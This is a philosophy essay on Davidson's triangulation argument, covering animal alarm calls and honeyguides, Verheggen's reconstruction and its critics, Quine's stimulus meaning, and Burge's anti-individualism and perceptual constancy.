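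Fischer (2020) notes in *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, a review of the research, that infant monkeys give the alarm call even to falling leaves. They do not copy this from adults, who ignore leaves. Over time they learn that leaves are harmless, and they stop. We could say that an infant is wrong about the leaf and later finds out, or that a broad disposition has become narrower. Nothing in the monkey's behaviour seems to favour the first description.

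Fischer's other evidence supports Davidson's caution. When researchers flew a drone over West African green monkeys, the monkeys gave calls much like a vervet's eagle alarm, though they had never seen a drone before. This suggests that the link between a threat from the air and that call is largely inborn. But the monkeys learn how to respond to sounds. After seeing the drone, they scanned the sky when they heard a recording of its hum. Fischer compares the meaning of an alarm call to the way smoke indicates fire, and sees no fundamental difference between learning from a call and learning from the hum, which is neither true nor false.

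Honeyguides, birds that lead people to bees' nests, are a harder case because bird and human each respond to the other's signals. Yao honey-hunters in Mozambique attract honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds respond to this call in particular. According to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016), Spottiswoode played recordings on experimental honey-hunting trips of the traditional call, of arbitrary words called out by honey-hunters, or of another bird species. Compared with the other sounds, the traditional call raised the chance of being guided by a honeyguide from about 33% to 66%, and the overall chance of finding a nest this way from 17% to 54%.

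The experiment shows that the bird adjusts to what its partner does, so its behavior is less rigid than Davidson suggested when he said that it "follows a set pattern". But a bird can respond to one call more than another without having any idea that it might lead its followers to the wrong place.

Honeyguides sometimes lead people to the wrong place. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, report that of 108 hunts in 2018, three ended at a snake and one at a dead mammal instead of at bees. In one case a honeyguide led its followers 838 metres to a puff adder and then went silent, as honeyguides do when they reach a nest. Some honey-hunting peoples believe the birds do this to punish people who failed to leave them wax, and others take it as a warning of danger. The researchers found that these misdirections were no more common after hunts without a reward.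 They think the bird had probably misremembered a location, though they have very few cases to go on.

When a honeyguide leads someone to a snake instead of a bees' nest, we might say that it "misremembered" where the nest was. Davidson would say that this is an onlooker's judgment, which we can make because we know what honeyguides usually lead people to. A biologist could reply that the bird has some inner record of the nest's location, which can be inaccurate whether or not the bird knows it. Both descriptions fit the bird's flight to the snake, so the field data can't decide between them.

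According to Verheggen, the philosopher Dorit Bar-On argues that animals and young children have a kind of thought that is "neither purely reactive nor fully reflective", and that they can express it to one another without language. If she is right, Davidson's distinction between reacting and thinking is too sharp.

### Why language, and why no analysis

Davidson calls the triangle "necessary, but not sufficient" for thought. He says the two creatures must also communicate in language, an answer he himself describes as unhelpful.

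Davidson argues that without language, A and B cannot make use of the fact that they are reacting to the same thing. If A makes one noise at the plywood and B makes another, or none, their noises don't conflict. Once they share a language, B can say "That's not a cow", and both can see that one of them must be wrong. In "The Second Person", Davidson adds that B can know that A is reacting to the same object as he is only if he knows that she has that object in mind. She must know the same about him, and Davidson thinks they can know such things about each other only by communicating. This explains well how people who talk could get the idea of a shared world that they may be wrong about, but it is less clear why nobody could get that idea in another way.

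Explaining thought by language is unhelpful because anyone who has language already has thoughts, so the explanation assumes what we wanted to explain. Davidson did not believe that anyone could do better. In his view, we can't state the difference between having a concept and following a routine without using the ideas of meaning and belief.

Davidson's account of how a child learns a first word leaves one step unexplained. At first the child just learns to connect a sound with a sight. She cannot doubt whether the word applies, because the first examples give the word its meaning for her. If her father, fooled by the plywood, points to it and says "cow", he has made a mistake but she hasn't. She can make mistakes only later, once the word has a meaning for her. Correcting her doesn't guarantee that she will reach that point, since she might learn only to avoid being corrected. At some point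 she comes to understand the gap between her use of the word and her father's as the possibility of being wrong. Davidson says that how this happens "is probably beyond our powers to tell".

Davidson denies that the lack of a reduction makes thought mysterious, and it would be unfair to demand one from him when he has argued that none is possible. But if nobody can explain how two creatures get from mismatched reactions to the idea of error, it is hard to be confident that one creature alone could never acquire that idea in another way.

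### Verheggen's reconstruction

Verheggen tries to supply the missing confidence by bringing together the question of which cause counts and the question of what a mistake would be. Verheggen sets out the argument in thirteen steps, which come down to these:

1. The content of a basic thought or utterance depends partly on what has typically caused thoughts or utterances like it.
2. The distance problem and the aspect problem leave those causes ambiguous.
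3. Reacting to things does not settle the aspect, either for a solitary creature or for two that react together without language. Any set of causes has endless properties in common.
4. So the speaker must help to settle it herself, by determining which causes are similar to which.
5. To do this, she must be able to distinguish causes that really are similar from causes that only seem similar to her. Otherwise, whatever she said would be correct.
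6. Anyone who can draw that distinction has the concept of objectivity. Nobody can have thoughts with settled contents, then, without having this concept.
7. People who talk to each other are in a position to have it. They can disagree about something in front of them and resolve the disagreement in a way that does not depend on the mere word of either.
8. A solitary creature is not in that position, because she would always have the only say in any disagreement with herself.
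9. Therefore only someone who has triangulated in language can have thoughts or mean anything by her words.

Steps 4 to 6 connect the two questions. Fixing what "cow" is about already involves treating some uses as mistakes, so a speaker cannot do it first and only afterwards discover that she can misapply the word. Verheggen stresses that the connection is conceptual and that neither achievement comes before the other in time. The argument allows that someone could mean table by "table" without ever having triangulated on a table, provided that she had fixed the meanings of some of her other words by triangulation.

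Ludwig calls this "a really neat idea" and thinks Davidson would have approved of it. He sees that it lets Verheggen use each half of the argument to defend the other. If someone proposes a way to learn about error without conversation, she can reply that it would leave the learner's thoughts without settled contents. She can also answer proposals for fixing contents without conversation by saying that they would not supply the concept of objectivity.

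He also finds step 4 puzzling, because a speaker who decides which causes her thoughts are about must already be able to think. Verheggen accepts this circularity because, like Davidson, she is not trying to explain thought in terms of something else. The argument then depends mainly on steps 7 and 8, where she has to show that two people can do something that one cannot.

### Could a solitary creature find out that it was wrong?

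In an example that predates Verheggen's reconstruction, Ludwig describes someone who thinks she sees a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, she sees only a small withered tree in the same place. Her two beliefs conflict only when combined with the assumptions that two objects can't be in one place at once, that trees don't take root in minutes, and that men don't turn into trees. She has to give something up, probably the belief that she saw a man. Ludwig concludes that one person looking twice can have the contrasting perspectives that Davidson thought only communication could provide.

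Ludwig adds that even if the concept of error requires a second thinker, the two thinkers need not share a language. When a dog barks up the wrong tree, we explain this by saying that it thinks the squirrel is up there, though we share no language with the dog. Davidson doubted that dogs have such beliefs, because they lack most of what we know about squirrels and trees. Ludwig replies that this may show only that our words are too fine-grained for a dog's thoughts. Several descriptions of what the dog thinks might then be equally good, just as temperature can be measured on several scales.

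The reconstruction offers an answer to the hillside example. Ludwig's walker starts out with thoughts about men and trees, and the contents of those thoughts are already settled. By steps 3 to 6, she could not have had these thoughts without the concept of objectivity, so she can't acquire it by walking up the hill. This answer is good as long as step 8 is true. If a solitary creature could acquire settled contents and the concept of objectivity together, the walker might have done so by herself on earlier walks.

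In her book with Robert Myers, Verheggen defends step 8 with an example about blackberries. A solitary woman has often picked them from a particular bush. One day she finds a bush with no berries on it. It may be the same bush, now bare, or she may have taken a wrong turn. Verheggen says that whichever she concludes "will be correct, according to her", and that she has no objective way to decide. If two people disagree about the bush, neither can settle the matter alone. They have to agree, or at least agree to disagree, and even that requires agreeing on how to understand each other's words.

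In the blog post *Triangulation*, the philosopher Tim Thornton imagines the solitary woman with a map of the wood that shows the distances between the trees in paces. She can use it to work out which trees should be nearby if she took a wrong turn and which should be nearby if she didn't. She can also consult her diary, search the ground for pips and look for signs that birds have been feeding. None of this is conclusive, and she may later find reasons to change her mind again. But scientists are in the same position, since their evidence always fits more than one theory. Thornton argues that if inconclusive evidence erased the difference between being right and seeming right, it would do so in science too.

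Verheggen had objected in the book that anyone who describes the woman as having beliefs begs the question against Davidson. Thornton answers that we may provisionally assume she has them, to see whether she can meet Davidson's condition. Davidson and Verheggen do the same for people who triangulate. Verheggen describes her own procedure similarly in her 2020 reply to Ludwig, which came out before Thornton's post. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, she grants the solitary creature thoughts, though not the concept of objectivity, and asks whether it could acquire the concept by disagreeing with itself. She argues that it could not settle the disagreement objectively, so it could not have the concept, and therefore could not have had thoughts.

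That removes the dispute about who is begging the question, but it doesn't meet Thornton's objection. The reductio works only if the solitary woman can't settle anything objectively, and the examples of the map and the pips are meant to show that she can. Whether there are berries on the bush doesn't depend on her judgment, even if she is the only one judging.

A defender of Verheggen could point out that the woman also has to interpret the map. If she paces out the distance and finds a rock where she expected a tree, she might decide that her strides have shortened, or that the mark on the map stood for rocks all along, and nobody will correct her. But when B tells A that she has taken a wrong turn, A has to interpret his words too, and she might decide that "wrong turn" is his phrase for a pleasant detour. If doubts about interpretation undermine the map, they also undermine the conversation.

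The defender might then say that B, unlike a map, would protest at being misunderstood. Company does seem to be an advantage here, since it gives A more chances to discover a mistake, and B may notice things that she would not. Thornton can admit all this and still ask why thought should depend on it. He imagines two previously solitary people who communicate only in writing, exchanging the same kinds of maps, diaries and competing theories that each had made alone. It is hard to see why crossing out a diary entry should count as correcting a mistake only if somebody else might have crossed it out.

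### Does a pair have anything that a solitary creature lacks?

Ludwig used his castaways, Robin and Friday, to argue that whatever is unsettled for one creature may remain unsettled for two. In the same 2020 paper, he objects to Verheggen's saying that the pair at the blackberry bush "disagree" and "negotiate", because only creatures that already have thoughts and the concept of objectivity can do either. If we grant the solitary creature those thoughts and that concept too, Ludwig says, it can discover that new evidence contradicts something it thought.

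He asks Verheggen only what in the behaviour of two creatures, described without assuming that they think, could make the difference. He isn't asking for a definition of thought in other terms. Davidson can't dismiss this question as a demand for reduction, because he wanted behaviour and surroundings to settle what creatures think. So if two creatures have thoughts and a solitary one has none, something in their behaviour should account for it.

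Verheggen replies that she treats the two cases alike, since she begins by granting thoughts to both the pair and the solitary creature. She says we can then make sense of the pair having the concept of objectivity, because we can make sense of their settling disputes objectively, but we can't do this for the solitary creature. This answers Ludwig's complaint about her wording, since someone who argues by reductio may describe a creature as thinking in order to show that it couldn't be thinking. But she doesn't explain what a pair has that a solitary creature lacks, except by repeating that only a pair can settle disputes objectively.

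Verheggen also objects that Ludwig begs the question by giving no clue to what made it possible for Robin, a chance duplicate of an ordinary person, to have a language. She wants an account, from the creature's own point of view, of how it could have come to settle what its words mean. This is a reasonable complaint against simply declaring that Robin can think. But Friday is a duplicate too, and Ludwig is using the castaways to compare one creature with two. If we learn nothing from Robin because her abilities have no history, we learn nothing from the pair's first conversation either, and the comparison still doesn't favour the pair.

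Ludwig ends by offering Davidson a compromise. If Robin's behaviour is enough to settle what she thinks, and she has a language, Davidson could still hold that a thinker must be able to speak to others and interpret them. He would only have to give up the claim that she must actually have done so. Verheggen rejects this because Ludwig hasn't explained how a solitary creature could settle which aspects of things it is responding to, or why it wouldn't need to. Ludwig does need to explain this if he wants to say that Robin's thoughts have settled contents. But Verheggen says in the same set of replies that we cannot describe how any particular speaker solved the aspect problem without already using the notion of meaning, and that applies even to speakers who have had company all their lives.

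## Quine: content from stimulation of the senses

Davidson relied on a second creature to pick out the cause that determines content. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine had tried to do without one by tying the meaning of an observation sentence to the stimulation of the speaker's own sense organs.

Quine explained the idea by describing a linguist who wants to learn the language of a people no outsider has met, without a dictionary or an interpreter. He called this radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that he means "Rabbit". To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" on other occasions and notes when the man assents, when he dissents and when he does neither.

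According to Quine, a correct translation of "Gavagai" preserves its stimulus meaning. Stimulus meaning has a positive part, the range of stimulations that would prompt the man to assent, and a negative part, the range that would prompt him to dissent. Kemp (2022) explains in *Observation Sentences Revisited* that a stimulation is the nearly simultaneous firing of some of a person's sensory receptors. For the woman at the gate, the positive stimulus meaning of "That's a cow" includes the pattern of firing she gets from a brown cow in sunshine, the different pattern from the same cow at dusk, and the pattern from a good plywood cow. The patterns she gets from ponies and empty fields belong to the negative part. In thick fog she would neither assent nor dissent, so the patterns she gets then belong to neither part.

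### The counterfeit rabbit

When the linguist equates "Gavagai" with "Rabbit", Quine says, "it is stimulations that must be made to match, not animals". *Between the Proximal and the Distal* (Vilardo 2022) quotes his explanation. If somebody replaced the rabbit with a counterfeit, the native speaker's receptors could fire in the same way and he would still assent. He might not assent when shown a real rabbit if the light were poor or the angle awkward.

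This helps the linguist translate people who make honest mistakes. If he matched sentences with animals, he would have to treat the man's assent to the counterfeit as evidence that "Gavagai" doesn't mean "Rabbit". When he matches them with stimulations instead, the assent supports the translation, because the linguist would have said "Rabbit" too. James points out that Quine can deal just as easily with Føllesdal's rabbit hidden behind a tree, since the pattern the man gets from the tree goes into the negative stimulus meaning.

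Quine's more general reason for starting at the sense organs was his empiricism, the view that all our evidence about the world comes through the senses. Earlier empiricists had described this evidence as sensations or sense data, which only the person having them can inspect. Davidson says that Quine wanted "a scientifically respectable substitute" for these, and the firing of nerve endings is at least a physical event.

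### The rabbit and the warthog

Davidson criticized Quine's account in "Meaning, Truth and Evidence", which he presented at a 1988 conference on Quine in St. Louis and published in 1990. He called the account a proximal theory of meaning, on which two people's observation sentences have the same meaning if the same patterns of stimulation prompt assent to them. Davidson preferred a distal theory, on which the sentences have the same meaning if the same objects and events prompt assent to them.

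Davidson asked his audience to imagine a speaker with a "rearranged sensorium", in whom a warthog produces the pattern of stimulation that a rabbit produces in Davidson. We can call this speaker Walter and his interpreter Ruth. Suppose that Walter learned "Gavagai" from neighbours with ordinary senses, who say it when they see warthogs. Like them, he now says it when he sees warthogs, and he gets out of the animals' way. As far as his neighbours can tell, he has never misused the word.

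Ruth translates Walter by matching stimulations. When a warthog passes and Walter says "Gavagai", his receptors fire as hers do when she sees a rabbit, so she has to translate him as saying "Rabbit". This translation makes Walter wrong every time he calls a warthog "Gavagai", even though he deals with warthogs as well as anyone. On the distal theory, Ruth would translate "Gavagai" as "Warthog", and Walter would be right.

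Walter can translate Ruth by the same method. She says "Rabbit" when her receptors fire in the pattern that makes him say "Gavagai", so he takes her to be reporting a gavagai every time she sees a rabbit. Each thinks the other is systematically mistaken. Each person's sentences fit their own stimulations perfectly, so Ruth can't tell from her stimulations that she is the one who sees the world correctly. Davidson says that a person in this position might begin to wonder "what it could mean to get it right". His other examples include Martians who locate objects by sonar and brains in vats that could be wrong about almost everything because mad scientists supply their stimulation.

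The example also shows that the proximal theory makes meaning private. What Walter means by "Gavagai" depends on his wiring, which neither he nor his neighbours have ever seen. *Linguistic Practice and Its Discontents* (George 2004) quotes a similar complaint from Føllesdal. Føllesdal pointed out that he could not observe other people's sensory stimuli and had never observed his own, so he could hardly have learned a language by comparing them.

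### Is Walter wrong?

Greimann (2005), in *Davidson's Criticism of the Proximal Theory of Meaning*, argues that Davidson mixes the proximal and distal theories. On the proximal theory as Greimann understands it, an observation sentence is true if the speaker's present stimulation belongs to its positive stimulus meaning. Walter's stimulation does, so his sentence is true, even when we translate it as "Rabbit". A brain in a vat would speak truly for the same reason. Davidson finds a mistake only because he applies a distal test by checking whether a real rabbit is there.

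Greimann doesn't think this saves the proximal theory. If the truth of a sentence depends only on the speaker's receptors, we get what he calls "semantic solipsism". He compares it with a view Gottlob Frege attacked, on which "the Moon" stands for an idea in the speaker's mind. If each of us were talking about our own Moon, one person could truly say of his what another truly denied of hers, and they wouldn't be disagreeing.

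The theory also gives the wrong result for the plywood cow. The woman at the gate is disposed to assent to "That's a cow" when she receives the pattern of stimulation that the plywood produces. That pattern therefore belongs to the sentence's positive stimulus meaning, so on Greimann's reading what she says is true. Quine's method lets the linguist allow for counterfeits, but if it also determines when sentences are true, nobody can mistake a counterfeit for the real thing.

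Bergström, in *Davidson's objections to Quine's empiricism*, defends a version of Quine's view on which such mistakes are possible. He imagines that someone makes his nerve endings fire by remote control, just as they do when he sees rain. He says "It's raining", and he is wrong because it isn't. Bergström thinks Quine recognized both a sentence's empirical meaning, which depends on stimulation, and its "immanent" meaning, which is its truth condition. We state the truth condition in our own language by saying that "It's raining" means that it is raining. This fits a 1993 note in which Quine protested that "my position in semantics is as distal as his".

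On Bergström's version, the woman can be mistaken about the plywood cow, but stimulus meaning doesn't explain why. If the pattern at her receptors doesn't determine when "That's a cow" is true, something else must. Saying that the sentence is true if the thing in view is a cow doesn't tell us what that is, because it repeats the word "cow" without settling whether her word covers plywood cows.

Bergström replies to the warthog argument that Davidson's example is impossible. A stimulus meaning consists of sets of one person's receptors, and Walter doesn't have Ruth's receptors, so their sentences cannot share a stimulus meaning. This seems too quick, because we can tell much the same story about one person at two different times, as Bergström himself does. He imagines someone who has learned "That's red" in the usual way and then puts on spectacles that make green things produce his old "red"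 stimulations. On the distal theory, Bergström says, "That's red" now means "That's green". He thinks it more natural to say that the man still means red and is systematically wrong about green things.

Most people would probably agree with Bergström about someone who put on the spectacles this morning. But Davidson can agree too, because in *Externalisms* he says that a word gets its meaning from the situations in which we learn it, and this man learned "red" from red things. Walter is different because he has always had his unusual senses and learned "Gavagai" from warthogs. If the man had worn the spectacles since birth and learned "red" from the same tomatoes and fire engines as everyone else, it would be odd to say he was wrong about them.

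Bergström also argues that the distal theory has trouble explaining mistakes. He imagines looking through a window and saying "It's raining" when someone is watering the lawn with a sprinkler. The sprinkler caused his utterance, but his sentence wasn't about sprinklers. Davidson would say that a sentence gets its content from its typical cause, which in this case is rain. Bergström replies that yesterday's rain and today's rain are different events, so we need to know what makes them the same kind of event. If it is that we respond to both with the same words, then our verbal dispositions fix the meaning, not the events. This is a good objection to a distal theory that considers one speaker at a time. It is close to the objection Quine had raised with Davidson in conversation, which Davidson tried to answer by introducing a second creature.

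### Quine gives up shared stimulations

More than twenty years before the St. Louis conference, Quine himself had noticed a problem with comparing people's stimulations. *Word and Object* assumes that two people can have the same stimulation. In a 1965 lecture, he admitted that this would require matching receptors, which is implausible and "surely ought not to matter", and asked, "What will we do when we get to Mars?"

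In 1981 Quine tried defining observation sentences for one speaker at a time. A sentence is observational for someone if, whenever the same set of her receptors fires, she gives the same verdict on it. It is observational for a community if it is observational for every member. Bergström pointed out a flaw in this definition at the St. Louis conference. Suppose one person says "Gavagai" whenever she sees a rabbit and her neighbour says it whenever he sees rain. Each is consistent, so the sentence is observational for both of them and therefore for the pair, but they don't share a language.

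Quine therefore added a condition in 1990, when he said he had moved to a position between his old view and Davidson's. The members of the community must also agree in their verdicts when they witness the occasion. To judge whether someone has witnessed it, we imagine ourselves in her place. Quine says that parents do this when they teach a child to talk, and that linguists do it in the field. In *Pursuit of Truth* he decided that his account did not need any likeness between different people's stimulations.

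Bergström thinks a proximal theory can survive this change. He suggests that the meaning of an observation sentence for someone is her disposition to assent to it or dissent from it on various occasions. Two people mean the same thing by the sentence if they have the same disposition. Since each person's disposition depends on which stimulations prompt her to assent, Bergström concludes that proximal stimuli still determine meaning.

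Davidson had already called a similar proposal "a distal theory in transparent disguise", and the description fits Bergström's too. Ruth and Walter don't share any receptors, so the occasions on which they both assent must be occasions in the world around them. If Walter's wiring changed overnight but he went on saying "Gavagai" on the same occasions, Bergström would have to say that he still meant the same thing. Walter's receptors help explain why he has his disposition, but we can say what the disposition is without mentioning them.

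Quine still refused to say that observation sentences get their meaning from objects. Kemp gives several of his reasons. Some observation sentences, such as "It's dark", have no obvious object. Quine didn't want to say that these are about situations, because he thought situations were too vague and too much like the facts and propositions he had spent his career avoiding. He also wanted to explain how people with different nervous systems can talk about the same things. Kemp thinks that if we start from shared objects, we assume that people can do this and don't explain how.

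Kemp proposes to keep what Quine wanted from stimulus meaning but move it just outside the body. He would replace the firing of receptors with the light, sound, heat and chemicals within about a centimetre of the speaker, which he calls the stimulus field. A researcher would record a sentence, a place on the body, what is present there and the speaker's verdict. One entry might be "Rotten eggs?", the nose, hydrogen sulphide, yes. The sentence's field for the whole community would include whatever gets the same verdict from, say, 95% of the speakers tested.

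This proposal handles Walter's case well. The light that reaches his eyes from a warthog is much like the light that reaches Ruth's, however his nerves process it, so his "Gavagai" matches her "Warthog". It does less well with the Martians, who would respond to echoes from the warthog where Ruth responds to light. Kemp says that to translate creatures with unfamiliar senses, we would have to find out what in their surroundings was affecting them. The linguist would then be looking for the warthog. The plywood cow is also still a problem, because a good enough fake sends the same light to the woman's eyes as a cow does.

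### Is radical translation already triangulation?

In *Externalisms*, Davidson calls radical translation a "precursor" of triangulation. Quine's official standard for a translation was that patterns of stimulation should match, but no translator knows these patterns, even her own. Davidson says that in practice she relies on what she perceives around her and assumes that the speaker perceives it too. In his view, they are then already triangulating.

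Davidson developed this reading in "Quine's Externalism", which he read at Boston University in January 1998 with Quine in the chair and published in 2003. He argued that Quine's account of how people learn and translate words combines perceptual externalism with social externalism. The account is perceptual because a learner who is taught a word by pointing connects it with something in the world, and social because teacher and learner have to agree about the circumstances that prompt the word. Quine had come close to saying this in 1974, when he wrote that for a child to learn "red", parent and child must both see red, and one of them must see that the other sees it. Johan Modée (2000) supports Davidson in *Observation sentences and joint attention*, arguing that an account of how children learn to talk based on joint attention to external things fits studies of child development better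 than Quine's does.

Vilardo finds both the proximal and the distal view in *Word and Object*. Quine opens the preface by saying that language "is a social art", and he compares speakers of one language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs inside. These remarks fit badly with his demand that the linguist match stimulations, which are more like the twigs. Vilardo suggests that the dispute with Davidson was one of the main reasons why Quine revised his account. It may well have affected how he revised it, but he had admitted that people don't share receptors long before Davidson published his criticism.

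George reports that Quine would have rejected the suggestion that he changed his mind about what a translation has to preserve. Late in life, Quine said that his interest in stimulation "concerned not what the translator does or should do, but why it works". That is a fair description of his later work, but it is hard to reconcile with the counterfeit rabbit passage, where he says what has to match before we can equate two sentences.

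Even if Davidson is right about how Quine's linguist works, it doesn't follow that Quine accepted the conclusion Davidson drew from triangulation. The linguist finds out what "Gavagai" means by interacting with the local man, but the word had a meaning before she arrived. The man did learn it from other people, but Davidson's view also requires that nobody could have had thoughts about rabbits without such a history. Davidson acknowledges that Quine never made this further claim. He says that, for Quine, other people help us gain knowledge and make it more precise, but nothing in principle stops us from coming to understand the world by ourselves.

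James notes that Davidson came to regard the argument over stimuli as "a relatively minor corollary" of a disagreement about knowledge. Davidson held that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, so the firing of receptors may cause the woman to believe that there is a cow but can't justify her belief. Bergström replies that if someone has learned to use "It's raining" properly and her receptors fire in the right way, she is normally justified in assenting to it. Bergström may be right even if Davidson is right that the content of the sentence comes from rain.

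### Harmony without interaction

Once Quine had given up shared stimulations, he had to explain why the linguist and the local man agree. When they see one rabbit and then another, the two occasions seem alike to each of them by their own standards, even though their receptors may have little in common. In "Progress on Two Fronts" (1996), Quine called this a "preestablished harmony" of standards of perceptual similarity. He took the phrase from Leibniz, who believed that the basic substances of the world never act on one another and that God coordinated them from the start.

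We can test a person's standards of similarity. Suppose we reward an infant for reaching out when it sees a rabbit and later penalize it for reaching out when it sees a cat. Then we show the infant a hare. If the infant reaches out despite the penalty, the hare is more like the rabbit than like the cat by the infant's standards. We can test another infant in the same way and compare the results without knowing anything about their nerves.

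Quine explained the harmony between people's standards of similarity by natural selection. Animals expect things that seem alike to have similar consequences, and those whose expectations were usually right were better at catching prey and avoiding predators. Over many generations, their standards of similarity came to fit patterns in their surroundings. People inherit these standards from common ancestors, so their standards also fit one another. Quine summed this up as "Harmony without interaction".

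This is a plausible explanation of why translation usually succeeds. Quine thought it also explained why two observers agree about "the shared distal subject matter" and not about their separate stimulations. But the harmony only ensures that they group the same occasions together. Each occasion includes a rabbit, some light and a pattern of firing in each observer, and the observers would group the occasions the same way whichever of these the word was about. It doesn't help to appeal to natural selection again and say that our ancestors ate rabbits, not patterns of light, because an ancestor who responded to the patterns that rabbits usually produce would have eaten just as well.

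Quine could reply that we shouldn't expect "Gavagai", taken as a whole sentence, to be about one particular thing. As Kemp explains, Quine thinks speakers refer to objects only when they have devices such as pronouns, plurals and ways of saying that this is the same rabbit as before. Until then, they have only a sentence that they accept on some occasions and reject on others. If this is right, the aspect problem gives no reason to think a solitary creature is worse off than a pair, because a pair who used only observation sentences wouldn't have solved it either.

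Quine's account of mistakes doesn't obviously require a second person. He held that theories go wrong when the observations they predict fail to occur. Suppose the woman at the gate accepts the sentence "Whenever there's a cow, there's a smell of cow." She walks up to the plywood and smells only paint. She has to give up either that sentence or her claim that there is a cow in front of her, and she can do this alone. Davidson would object that she has only had an expectation broken, but the same is true of his own two observers until they share a language.

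Pearson (2011), in *Distinguishing W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson*, thinks the two philosophers disagree about what other people contribute. For Quine, other speakers object when someone misapplies a sentence, but she can always decide that she has mistranslated them and carry on as before. For Davidson, interpreting someone at all means treating her as having beliefs that might be true where one's own are false. Davidson said he had no idea how anyone could learn to distinguish what she believes from what is true except by communicating. Pearson says Quine would regard this as a report of what Davidson could imagine, not as evidence about what a mind requires.

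## Burge: content from the normal cause of a perception

Tyler Burge agrees with Davidson, against the Quine of *Word and Object*, that the contents of perceptual beliefs depend on things in the world and not just on stimulation of the senses. But he rejects Davidson's the view that a creature needs other creatures in order to perceive those things, as Quine does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Davidson directed Burge's dissertation at Princeton, where Burge received his doctorate in 1971.

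Burge calls his view anti-individualism. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he defines it as the view that most representational mental states "depend constitutively on relations to a wider environment". A state is representational if its function is to be about something and it can be accurate or inaccurate. Beliefs and perceptions are representational, but a tickle isn't. The dependence is constitutive because these relations are part of what makes the state what it is. For perceptions, the relations are mostly causal and may lie in the creature's own past or in the evolution of its species, whereas Davidson counted only the individual's history.

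### Shadows and cracks

"Individualism and Self-Knowledge", the 1988 paper that Davidson cites, is mainly about how we know our own thoughts. If the woman at the gate can think about cows only because of how she is related to her surroundings, it might seem that she has to investigate them to find out what she is thinking. Burge replies that when she thinks "I am thinking that there's a cow", her thought about the cow is part of her thought about herself, so her surroundings give the same content to both.

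This reply is based on the view Davidson criticizes, that a perceptual belief is about its normal cause. Verheggen quotes Burge's 1986 statement of the view, which says that the natures of a person's thoughts are "determined partly by normal relations" between her and the environment.

Burge supported the view that year with a thought experiment. Suppose a woman often sees small, thin shadows. One day a crack of the same size and shape produces the same pattern on her retinas, and she mistakes it for a shadow. Now imagine a world in which she never encounters such shadows and cracks have always produced that pattern, but everything inside her skin has the same history. Burge says that in this world she correctly sees the crack as a crack. The content of her perception must therefore depend partly on what normally causes it.

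This suggests a simple account of error, on which a perceptual belief is false when the thing in view is not of the kind that normally causes such beliefs. Burge also discusses perceptual error in the 1988 paper, and *Burge on our privileged access to the external world* quotes his remarks on "brute errors", which are not due to "carelessness, malfunction, or irrationality". Such errors are possible because the nature of physical objects does not depend on how we perceive them. Davidson's remark that Burge "gives no serious account of error" therefore seems a little harsh.

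But the simple account doesn't remove Davidson's difficulty. Burge describes the normal causes in the first world as shadows, but they were also all thin dark marks, and so is the crack. If the woman's perception is about thin dark marks, she makes no mistake in either world. To find a mistake, we must already have decided that shadows are the relevant kind. Verheggen notices the same problem in Hilary Putnam, another early externalist, who has already chosen the relevant kind when he says that "water" gets its meaning from the liquid that normally causes people to use the word.

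The thought experiment doesn't help with the distance problem either. The pattern on the woman's retinas is a normal cause of her perception in both worlds. If the perception were about that pattern, it would have the same content in both. So when Burge concludes that the contents differ, he assumes that she perceives something beyond her eyes, which is what Davidson wanted explained.

In *Social anti-individualism, objective reference* (2003), Burge disputed Davidson's claim that objective thought requires other people. The paper was part of a symposium, and Davidson replied to the contributors in *Responses to Barry Stroud, John McDowell, and Tyler Burge* (2003). Burge answers Davidson most fully in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), where he relies more on the science of vision than on thought experiments.

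### How a cow keeps its size

Vision scientists begin with a difficulty much like the distance problem. A small object nearby and a large object farther away can cast the same image on the retina, so the image alone doesn't determine what is out there. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. Animals get around well enough to show that their visual systems usually solve it.

Suppose the cow is 1.5 metres tall and stands 10 metres from the gate. For a rough calculation, we can treat the eye as a pinhole 17 millimetres in front of the retina. The height of the image is the cow's height times 17 millimetres, divided by the cow's distance, or about 2.55 millimetres. If the cow moves to 20 metres away, the image shrinks to half that height, but the cow doesn't seem to shrink. A calf half as tall, standing 10 metres away, casts an image of the same height as the distant cow's but looks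 much smaller.

| In view | Actual height | Distance | Height of retinal image | Height it appears to have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, near | 1.5 m | 10 m | 2.55 mm | about 1.5 m |
| Same cow, far | 1.5 m | 20 m | 1.28 mm | about 1.5 m |
| Calf, near | 0.75 m | 10 m | 1.28 mm | about 0.75 m |

The apparent height varies with the height of the animal, not with that of its image. In the first two rows the images differ but the apparent height is the same, while in the last two the images are the same height but the apparent height differs. A visual system could compute the apparent height by multiplying the height of the image by the distance and dividing by 17 millimetres. It would have to estimate the distance from other cues, such as the stretch of ground between the gate and the animal. Real size perception is less exact than the table, especially at long range.

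This is an example of a perceptual constancy, a capacity to represent something as the same despite large changes in proximal stimulation. There are constancies for colour and shape too. A white wall looks white all over even when half of it is in shade. In her *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, Coliva (2012) reports that Burge takes constancies to be necessary and sufficient for a sensory system to count as perceptual, though he is more confident that they are sufficient. The woman at the gate doesn't do the sum, and she couldn't say how her visual system arrives at its result. In Burge's view, the system doesn't represent the rule either, but conforms to it as planets conform to Kepler's laws.

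In 1990 the psychologists Slater, Mattock and Brown published a test of size constancy in newborn babies. They showed each baby one cube several times at different distances, so that the size of its retinal image kept changing. They then showed the baby this cube together with another twice or half as wide. They placed the smaller cube, about 5 centimetres wide, 30.5 centimetres away and the larger, about 10 centimetres wide, 61 centimetres away, so that the two retinal images were the same size. The babies looked longer at the new cube.

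Babies tend to look longer at things that are new, so these babies seem to have noticed a difference in the real size of the cubes. The size of the images can't explain why they looked longer, and moving the first cube around beforehand made it less likely that they were merely reacting to a change in distance. Newborns have had hardly any opportunity to watch other people react to cubes. If they can already respond to the size of a cube across changes in the image, they didn't acquire this ability by triangulating.

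### The list of stimulations again

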